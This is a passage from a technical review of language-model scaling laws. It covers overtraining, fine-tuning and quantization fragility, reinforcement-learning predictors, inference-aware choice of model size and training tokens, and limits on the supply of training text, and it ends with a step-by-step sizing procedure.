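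The two studies agree that loss predicts performance on knowledge tasks but not on some harder ones, and they offer similar explanations. Abnar and colleagues suspect that sparse models do too little computation per token when answering. As support, they report that asking for step-by-step reasoning, which adds computation, helped mixture-of-experts models more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. Nakamura and colleagues' failure to repair the mathematics scores by voting over many answers does not conflict with this, because voting leaves the computation behind each answer unchanged, while writing out steps increases it. Neither study isolated computation per token as the cause.

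*GLM-4.5* (2025), a technical report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, briefly reports a similar effect from adding attention heads, the parallel units that compare tokens with one another. The model has 355 billion total parameters, 32 billion of them active, and 96 attention heads, 2.5 times its developers' reference number. The extra heads did not improve training loss but consistently improved scores on MMLU and BBH. The developers also made the model deeper and narrower because they had found that deeper models reason better.

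The report gives no scores or losses for the models compared, so the size of the effect is unknown. It is still useful evidence from people designing a large model, who would have missed the benefit of the extra heads if they had judged designs by loss alone. Like sparsity, the number of heads and the depth are architectural choices, so these findings limit the broader claim that any two designs with equal loss perform alike.

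### Overtrained models that fine-tune worse

A model with a lower pretraining loss can also be worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. They chose each checkpoint's learning rate by performance on the fine-tuning task.

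The base model improved throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations, the checkpoint with 3 trillion pretraining tokens did worse than the one with 2.3 trillion. It was up to 3 percent worse on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2 percent worse on ARC, a general benchmark. Overall, it performed about as well as a checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens. This effect is called "catastrophic overtraining", although the measured drop is modest.

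They saw no such decline in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B. If the ratio determines when the harm begins, a 7-billion-parameter model would need around 18 trillion tokens to reach the ratio at which OLMo-1B began to decline.

To find the mechanism, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer. With further pretraining, perplexity after the noise fell at first, then rose once this growing sensitivity outweighed the benefit of more training. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

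Their mathematical model shows how this can happen. A two-layer linear network learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the error by σ². But noise with variance γ² in each of the network's weights then adds about 2dγ²σ to the error, where d is the number of dimensions. The net change is

(2dγ² − σ) × σ.

This is negative for strong features, so learning them improves even the noisy network. Once the remaining features are weaker than 2dγ², learning another one makes the noisy network worse.

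A smaller learning rate during fine-tuning can limit the damage, but it may also keep the model from learning the new task well. Even when the small models were fine-tuned at the best learning rate for the new task, their perplexity on the original text still rose with long pretraining for several tasks, including mathematics and code.

These results don't test the equal-loss claim, because the claim concerns base models and the results compare checkpoints with different losses. But they make it risky to apply the claim to fine-tuned models. A small overtrained model and a large undertrained one could have the same loss before fine-tuning and different abilities after it.

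### Learning-rate decay as an alternative cause

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes much of the fragility of models trained on more tokens to the decay of the learning rate during pretraining. Late checkpoints have usually trained with a lower learning rate as well as on more text, so the extra tokens may not be what makes them fragile.

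Their argument starts from a limit on how sharp a minimum can be. Suppose the loss along one direction is a simple bowl with curvature h. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots to a point further away, so training cannot settle there. Lowering the learning rate raises this limit, and training can then enter sharper regions. The same change to the parameters does more damage there, and fine-tuning is such a change. (Language models train with more complicated algorithms, so 2/η is only a guide.)

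One way to estimate sharpness is to add noise to a model's weights and measure how much its predictions change. Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B kept a constant learning rate for most of pretraining, and their sharpness stayed flat until the learning rate began to fall, then rose rapidly. From the same point, SmolLM3 also lost more of its general ability when fine-tuned.

The learning rate used in fine-tuning mattered too. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters. Among runs that reached the same training loss on the new data, those with a higher learning rate lost more of their general ability. This is another case of models with equal loss performing differently, but here the equal loss is the fine-tuning loss.

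They acknowledge that the evidence linking decay to sharpness is partly correlational. Springer and colleagues had also tried to control for decay in their small experiments by reducing the learning rate to zero in all runs. But every run used a cosine schedule, which stretches with the length of the run, so longer runs still spent more steps at low learning rates. Decay probably explains part of the fragility, and the number of tokens may also contribute.

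### Rounding weights to fewer bits

A similar dispute concerns quantization, which rounds a trained model's weights to fewer bits so that it takes less memory and often runs faster. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, rounded the weights of models with 30 million to 220 million parameters, trained on 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens. They described the added loss as

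δ = c × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/p),

where P is the number of bits per weight and a, b, c and p are fitted constants. The exponents a and b came out similar, so the damage depends approximately on tokens per parameter. With enough tokens per parameter or few enough bits, further pretraining raises the loss of the rounded model even though it lowers the loss of the original.

If this formula holds, two models with equal loss can have considerably different losses after rounding. The hypothetical 13-billion-parameter model that matches Gopher's calculated loss has about 750 times as many tokens per parameter as Gopher. If a and b were both 0.5, an illustrative value, rounding would add about 27 times as much loss to the smaller model as to Gopher.

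*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached the same conclusion from more than 1,500 rounded checkpoints. But Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that both studies failed to separate the effect of more tokens from that of a falling learning rate. They examined open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, the error from rounding to four bits changed little over trillions of tokens at a constant learning rate, then rose sharply when the learning rate fell.

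In a controlled test, they also trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and made separate versions by lowering the rate after different numbers of tokens, from about 12 billion to 100 billion. The rounding errors were similar however long the model had trained. When they repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with the original cosine schedule, the error grew with the number of tokens. With a constant rate followed by a short decay, the error grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and not at all in the 160-million-parameter one.

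In one of their comparisons, models trained with peak learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003 had similar validation losses, but those trained with the higher rate degraded less when their weights were rounded. Averaging checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate had a larger effect. The averaged model had a higher loss than models whose learning rate had decayed, but a lower loss once both were rounded to three bits.

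Curvature is the likely link, as with fine-tuning. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that sharpness rose when the learning rate decayed and was lower in models trained with higher peak rates. Rounding the weights changed them less in the sharper models but still raised the loss more.

These results show that a developer who plans to round a model's weights should compare losses after rounding. They do not contradict the equal-loss claim for unrounded base models. Changing the learning-rate schedule to make a model more robust may have drawbacks, however. *GLM-4.5* kept a cosine schedule because a constant rate followed by decay had given worse scores on general benchmarks in early experiments.

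### Predicting results after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning depends on the model already producing some correct answers, and average loss may not show how often it does. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking at coverage, which depends on how often the model gives good answers far too little probability.

Two hypothetical models both have an average loss of 3 nats per complete answer. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 5 percent on every question. Model B gives it a probability of 100 percent on nine questions out of ten and practically zero on the tenth.

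| Attempts per question | Questions A solves at least once | Questions B solves at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 10 | 40% | 90% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% |

Model B is far better with one attempt, but model A sometimes produces a correct answer to every question, which reinforcement learning can then strengthen. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for success when someone samples many answers and keeps the best. In their experiment on finding paths through graphs, average error kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage predicted success better when the number of attempts was large. Researchers usually cannot measure coverage exactly because that requires knowing the true probabilities of the text.

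In the most direct test, however, loss was a good predictor of results after reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess, where a program can check every move. The researchers pretrained transformers on moves from human games, fine-tuned them on lists of possible continuations that served as reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The reinforcement learning experiments covered 36 combinations of pretraining and later training, with four model sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

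At a fixed amount of compute for reinforcement learning, models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles on the first attempt. The rank correlation was 0.93 in strength at 10¹⁶ operations and 0.99 at 10²⁰. Loss was a weaker predictor of performance after fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning. The fitted law is

R = f(L) + g(N, D) × log₁₀(C_RL / 10²⁰),

where R is the share of puzzles solved, L is the pretraining loss and C_RL is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The function g gives the improvement from each tenfold increase in that compute. It grew mainly with the number of pretraining tokens and, more weakly, with model size.

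The formula predicts that models with equal loss will score the same after reinforcement learning only at the reference compute of 10²⁰ operations, where the second term is zero. If a small model matches a large one's loss by training on more tokens, it could well improve faster, because g depends more on tokens than on size. It would then score lower than the large model before the reference point and higher after it. Shen and colleagues did not test this with pairs matched on loss, and their correlations pool models of different sizes, which can hide a modest effect of size.

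Reinforcement learning consistently raised the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt. For models larger than 20 million parameters, it did little for the share solved at least once in 16 attempts, which more pretraining often improved. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves that had been very unlikely, but it also strengthened wrong moves. This fits the coverage argument, since a model that almost never finds the right move gives reinforcement learning few correct moves to strengthen.

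Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, using 14 checkpoints of a single 1-billion-parameter language model, saved after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of training. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again performed better after reinforcement learning, and those trained longer improved faster. Because the experiment used only one model size, it does not test whether small and large models with equal loss end up equally good.

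In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), pretraining checkpoints that were more likely to solve a problem at least once in k attempts were generally also more likely to do so after reinforcement learning. This suggests that a developer can estimate whether reinforcement learning will help a base model by sampling several answers from it instead of relying on its loss.

In the same study, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. The harm that Springer and colleagues found may therefore be smaller when developers use reinforcement learning directly, but Springer's team did not test this. Shen and colleagues' language model reached only 200 tokens per parameter, less than a tenth of the ratio at which OLMo-1B began to fine-tune worse.

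## Choosing model size and tokens when the model will be widely used

A compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that budget excludes the cost of running the finished model. That cost grows with the number of parameters, so developers who expect heavy use train a smaller model on more text. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter.

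### Adding the cost of use to the cost of training

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, count both costs. Let T be the number of tokens that a model will process for its users over its lifetime, including prompts and answers. Each takes about 2N operations, so the total compute is

6ND + 2NT.

They hold the loss fixed and look for the N and D with the smallest total. This treats models with the same loss as equally good, so it depends on the equal-loss claim. It also assumes the models would get the same demand, although a smaller model answers faster and might get more.

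Suppose a developer wants Chinchilla's loss from a model half its size. With the refitted constants of Besiroglu and colleagues:

1. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, has a size term of 0.081 and a data term of 0.075, which add up to 0.157 before rounding.
2. A 35-billion-parameter model has a size term of 0.104, which leaves 0.053 for the data term.
3. Solving 2085.43/D^0.3658 = 0.053 gives D ≈ 3.65 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter.
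4. Training then takes 7.7 × 10²³ operations instead of 5.9 × 10²³, an increase of about 1.8 × 10²³.
5. Each served token takes 7 × 10¹⁰ operations instead of 1.4 × 10¹¹. The smaller model therefore pays back its extra training cost after about 2.5 trillion served tokens.

That is 5 billion requests of 500 tokens each. Beyond that point, the smaller model is cheaper overall.

To find the best size for a given demand, set the derivatives to zero along the curve of equal loss. This gives

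αA/N^α = (βB/D^β) × (1 + T/(3D)).

With T = 0, this is the condition for an ordinary compute-optimal model. As T grows, the size term takes up more of the avoidable loss, which means a smaller model and more training tokens. The equation has no closed solution for N and D, so Sardana and colleagues solved the problem numerically. Doing the same with the refit gives the following models, all with Chinchilla's calculated loss:

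| Served tokens | Best model size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Total compute saved, compared with Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 0% |
| 1 trillion | 58 billion | 1.7 trillion | 30 | 2% |
| 10 trillion | 35 billion | 3.7 trillion | 110 | 26% |
| 100 trillion | 21 billion | 13 trillion | 620 | 60% |

A developer has to guess T before training, and in this example guessing too low wastes more compute than guessing too high. Training the 70-billion-parameter model and then serving 10 trillion tokens uses 36 percent more compute than the best model for that demand, while training the 35-billion-parameter model and then serving only 1 trillion tokens uses 17 percent more.

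The tokens and compute a smaller model needs to reach the same loss rise quickly as the model shrinks. Under the refit, halving the size of any compute-optimal model takes about 2.5 times the tokens and 26 percent more training compute. Cutting it to a quarter takes about 18 times the tokens and 4.5 times the compute. Below about 15 percent of the optimal size, no amount of text would be enough.

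Sardana and colleagues' examples use Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, which came from the faulty fit. To match the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model while serving 10 trillion tokens, they recommend training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data, which saves 28 percent of the total compute. With the refitted constants, the best choice is an even smaller model, with about 12 billion parameters and 4.2 times as much data, and the saving rises to 43 percent. Under the published constants, the compute-optimal model already needs far more training text, so the compute used for serving looks smaller by comparison.

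### From operations to money

The number of operations is an imperfect measure of cost because chips are often much less busy when they serve a model than when they train one. Training typically uses 40 to 60 percent of a chip's peak arithmetic speed. Reading a prompt can be almost as efficient, since the model processes many tokens at once. Writing an answer is slower because the model produces one token at a time and the chip is idle for much of that time while data arrives from memory. The chip can then run at as little as 1 percent of its peak speed.

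Sardana and colleagues estimate cost by dividing the number of operations for training, reading input and writing output by the hardware utilisation of each, then multiplying by its price. Their example assumes 50 percent utilisation for training and reading but 1 percent for writing, and a typical request of 70 input tokens and 215 output tokens. With 2 trillion served tokens, Chinchilla needs 1.3 percent more operations than the model of the same quality that needs the fewest, but it costs 36 percent more than the cheapest model of that quality.

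The same adjustment can greatly change the payback point. If every served token were an output token, generated at a fiftieth of the training utilisation, and chip time cost the same for serving as for training, the 35-billion-parameter model would recoup its extra training cost after about 50 billion tokens instead of 2.5 trillion. Better serving systems would raise the payback point.

Parameter count is a poor guide to the cost of running a model on long documents, because attention and memory also affect that cost. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of mixture-of-experts models, reports that the largest model activates more parameters than the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 but needs only 27 percent as many operations per token when the context is a million tokens long.

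The company's next report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a model that activates 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. This suits agents, which read far more than they write. The model also shrinks the key-value cache, the stored attention data for earlier tokens, to about a quarter of the size of its predecessor's. For such a model, we have to split 2NT into separate terms for reading and writing, and add a term for memory use.

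### Predicting the loss of overtrained models

The calculation is useful only if a scaling law still holds at hundreds of tokens per parameter. Gadre and colleagues tested this by training 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three web collections at 5 to 640 tokens per parameter.

If the two exponents in the additive law are equal, it can be written in terms of compute C and the ratio m = D/N:

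L = E + (a × m^η + b × m^(−η)) × C^(−η),

where η is half the common exponent. On logarithmic axes, the loss above E is then a straight line for each ratio, and all the lines have the same slope. Overtraining moves a model to a higher line, so it wastes some compute, but further compute still reduces the avoidable loss at the same rate. The measured slopes were nearly constant from 20 to 640 tokens per parameter. At 5 tokens per parameter, the models no longer followed the trend.

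They then predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 tokens per parameter. They fitted the prediction to five small runs that together used a three-hundredth of that model's compute, and it was within 0.7 percent of the measured loss. Four of the small runs had 20 tokens per parameter and one had 320, so the fit included some evidence about long training. The predicted average task error was within 3.6 percent of the measured error.

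Sardana and colleagues show what can go wrong without such evidence. They trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and the others on up to 1,000. The loss kept falling throughout, and average task scores rose with it. But when they fitted the additive law to growing subsets of the runs, the constants changed considerably:

| Runs in the fit | α | β | E |
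|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens per parameter | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Up to 500 tokens per parameter | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| All runs | 0.18 | 0.24 | 1.45 |

For a 1-billion-parameter model, the first and last fits both give a loss of about 2.73 at 20 tokens per parameter, but at 1,000 tokens per parameter they give 2.26 and 2.44, respectively. A developer who had only short runs would therefore greatly overestimate how much extra text lowers the loss. None of the fits described the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well.

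A likely reason is that the additive law leaves out the interaction between model size and data that Videau and colleagues measured. The law's errors reach several percent where N and D are most unbalanced, and it tends to underestimate the loss of a heavily overtrained model.

Because the loss curve is nearly flat, a small error in predicted loss greatly changes the estimate of how many tokens the model needs. If the refit's predictions for the 35-billion-parameter model were 0.7 percent too low, the model would need about 8.3 trillion training tokens to match Chinchilla, not 3.65 trillion. It would then have to serve almost 17 trillion tokens, instead of 2.5 trillion, before its savings in inference compute offset the extra training compute. Predicting an overtrained model's loss is therefore much easier than predicting how many tokens it needs to match a particular larger model.

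### The ratios developers use

The next table gives the ratios for some well-known models. Most of the figures come from two collections of developers' statements, Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* and the *synthetic pretraining tracker*. The DeepSeek-V4 figures come from the company's reports, and the GPT-3 figures come from Hoffmann and colleagues.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
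|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 175 billion | All | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 2022 | 70 billion | All | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 2023 | 70 billion | All | 2 trillion | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 2024 | 8 billion | All | 15 trillion | 1,880 | 1,880 |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 2024 | 70 billion | All | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
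| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 405 billion | All | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 2025 | 400 billion | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 55 | 1,290 |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 153 | 1,640 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 16 | 480 |
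| Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia) | 2025 | 30 billion | 3.5 billion | 25 trillion | 830 | 7,100 |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 38 | 710 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 670 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,460 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 552 billion | 16 billion when writing | 45 trillion | 82 | 2,810 |

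(DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also has 196 billion parameters in a separate lookup memory, and its training tokens include images.)

Developers often train all the models in a family on about the same text, so the smallest models have the highest ratios of tokens to parameters. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter. Demand is probably only part of the reason for this ratio, because small models also have to fit on phones and laptops, which limits N regardless of demand.

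According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training tokens per active parameter in models with downloadable weights grew 3.1-fold a year between 2022 and August 2025. By then, recent models were trained on about 20 times as many tokens per active parameter as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended.

Part of this growth comes from the switch to mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K2's ratio of tokens to parameters is 24 times Chinchilla's when counting only active parameters, but lower than Chinchilla's when counting all parameters. Unused experts lower the loss without adding compute, so neither ratio is directly comparable with the 20 tokens per parameter measured on dense models. Total parameters matter for ability as well as memory, since sparse models can do worse at mathematics when they have too few tokens per total parameter.

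The table leaves out most of the strongest models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter and token counts for their leading closed models. The *synthetic pretraining tracker* lists token counts as undisclosed for several models from Mistral, Cohere, xAI and AI21, which develop open-weight models. Epoch AI nevertheless gives 29 trillion tokens for Mistral Large 2 and 6.2 trillion for xAI's Grok-1. It marks the Grok-1 figure as speculative, and the Mistral figure is presumably an estimate too.

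### Limited text and repeated data

Overtraining uses up text quickly. At 10²⁶ operations, the refit recommends about 1 trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens. A model half that size would need about 41 trillion tokens to match it. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* cites projections that developers will largely exhaust the stock of high-quality human text within a few years. They would then have to repeat text or generate more.

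Qin and colleagues measured how much a repeated token is worth. They replace D in the additive law with an effective number of tokens,

D_eff = D × [1 + R × (1 − e^(−r/R))],

where D is now the number of different tokens and r is the number of extra passes over them. When r is small, a repeated token is worth almost as much as a new one. As r grows, the benefit levels off, and all the repetition together is worth at most R times the original text. They found that R falls as models get larger and as the ratio of fresh tokens to parameters rises.

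Their fitted constants give these values at 20 fresh tokens per parameter:

| Model size | Value of four passes, in passes over fresh text | Value of unlimited passes |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| 3 billion | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 70 billion | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The largest models in the fit had 600 million parameters, so the last row is an extrapolation of more than a hundredfold. If the extrapolation holds, repeating text does little to help overtrained models. The 35-billion-parameter model that needs 3.65 trillion tokens to match Chinchilla would need at least 2.5 trillion unique tokens, however often developers repeated them. The common rule that developers can repeat text about four times would apply only to models of around 3 billion parameters trained near the compute-optimal ratio.

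These estimates may be too pessimistic because Qin and colleagues used a fixed batch of 512 sequences. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* found that smaller batches delay overfitting. A 1.5-billion-parameter model with 1 billion unique tokens reached its lowest loss after 8 passes with batches of 512 sequences, and after 20 passes with batches of 64. Three further changes raised this to 32 passes: regrouping documents into new sequences for each pass, using one matrix for both the embedding table and the last layer, and applying weight decay (a steady pull towards zero) to that matrix. In total, the loss fell from 3.12 to 2.95.

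But small batches need many more steps, which have to run one after another. By the paper's extrapolation, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion unique tokens until repeating the data stopped helping could take over 20 years.

Altering the text can also help. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, a 150-million-parameter model trained on 75 million tokens reached its lowest loss, 4.015, at the 16th pass, after which the loss rose steadily. The best combination of changes lowered the minimum to 3.805 by replacing some input tokens with random ones, reversing some sequences and sometimes training the model to predict a token further ahead. The 1.5-billion-parameter and 150-million-parameter models in these examples had less than one fresh token per parameter, and neither study went above about 20. The results therefore apply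 to training when text is scarce and don't show how to overtrain a model.

Most large open-weight models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which seems to tolerate less repetition of training data than a dense design. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data than dense models with the same number of active parameters, from 80 million to 1 billion.

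Developers can also train on generated text. According to the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, Arcee's Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens, and its developers generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for it. But Qin and colleagues found that, at 20 fresh tokens per parameter, paraphrasing the data beat repeating it only for models below about 50 million parameters, and they predict that paraphrasing will not help models of 7 billion parameters or more. They generated their paraphrases with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, so the prediction may not apply to text from stronger models, such as the 30-billion-parameter one Nvidia used to rephrase text for Nemotron 3 Nano.

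### Long reasoning and repeated sampling

Models that reason at length before answering produce many more tokens per request, which raises T. In the example comparing models with 35 and 70 billion parameters, the smaller model's savings in serving compute offset its extra training compute after 5 billion requests of 500 tokens, but after only about 130 million requests of 20,000 tokens. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for served tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

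A smaller model can also use its lower cost per token to make more attempts. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, choose N, D and the number of attempts k together. They set one budget for training, 6ND, and another for use, 2Nk per token of output. One of their two models adds a term to the scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ.

Here, L is the average negative log probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With a fixed inference budget, k is inversely proportional to N. The last term therefore grows with model size, which moves the optimum towards smaller models trained on more tokens. Their other model, which predicts success rates directly and allows for differences in difficulty between questions, favours even more overtraining.

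They fitted both to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, including 21 overtrained models that they made for the study. The next table compares the best overtrained models with the best models from the ordinary range of ratios, at the same budgets for training and use. The scores are the share of questions solved at least once:

| Test | Best overtrained model | Best ordinary model |
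|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 49.9% (37 million parameters) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| SciQ | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.2% (611 million) |
| SciQ, after fine-tuning on answers | 66.8% (84 million) | 57.6% (347 million) |

Given the budgets, the 37-million-parameter model trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and had 27 attempts at each question. The 901-million-parameter model was undertrained, at only about 5 tokens per parameter, and had only one attempt at each question.

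Fine-tuning slightly reduced the recommended overtraining, as expected if overtrained models are harder to fine-tune, but the recommendation stayed above 20 tokens per parameter.

The results apply most directly to tasks where a program can check answers, such as mathematics and coding, because counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeds assumes that something can pick out the right answer. The models were also small, and the compute formula leaves out the extra compute that attention needs as answers get longer.

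Extra attempts or longer reasoning may not make up for everything a smaller model lacks. The two models in *DeepSeek-V4*, Flash and Pro, were trained on almost the same number of tokens. Flash activates about a quarter as many parameters as Pro, so by the 2N rule it can produce almost four times as many tokens for the same compute. With a larger reasoning budget, Flash performed about as well as Pro on reasoning tasks, but it remained behind on knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks. A developer who needs broad factual knowledge therefore has more reason to choose a larger model.

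### A procedure for choosing N and D

1. **Set the limits.** Work out the largest model that fits the available memory and answers quickly enough, and count how many different tokens of suitable text are available.
2. **Estimate use.** Forecast lifetime input and output tokens separately, including reasoning and repeated attempts. Make a low, a middle and a high forecast.
3. **Train small models on the planned data mix.** Vary N and D independently, tune the learning rate and batch size at each scale, and include some runs at ratios as high as the final model might need.
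4. **Fit more than one law.** Compare the additive law with Videau and colleagues' version, and test both on the longest runs after leaving those runs out of the fit. If they disagree about the planned model, more long runs are worth the cost.
5. **Trace the curve of equal loss.** Choose a target loss and find the tokens needed at each model size. Then add the costs of training and use, in money if possible. For a mixture-of-experts model, use active parameters to calculate compute and total parameters to calculate memory.
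6. **Check the text supply.** If the cheapest model needs more tokens than are available, count repeated tokens at their reduced value. If that is still not enough, choose a larger model.
7. **Allow for uncertainty.** The total cost changes slowly near its minimum. In the example with 10 trillion served tokens, a model of 25 or 50 billion parameters would use only 11 to 14 percent more compute than the best one. Choose a size that does reasonably well under all three forecasts of use, and avoid ratios far beyond those in the small runs.
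8. **Test the model in the form people will use.** Put two or three small models with similar losses but different ratios through the planned fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and rounding of weights, then compare their task scores. If the more overtrained ones do worse, move towards a larger model with fewer tokens per parameter.
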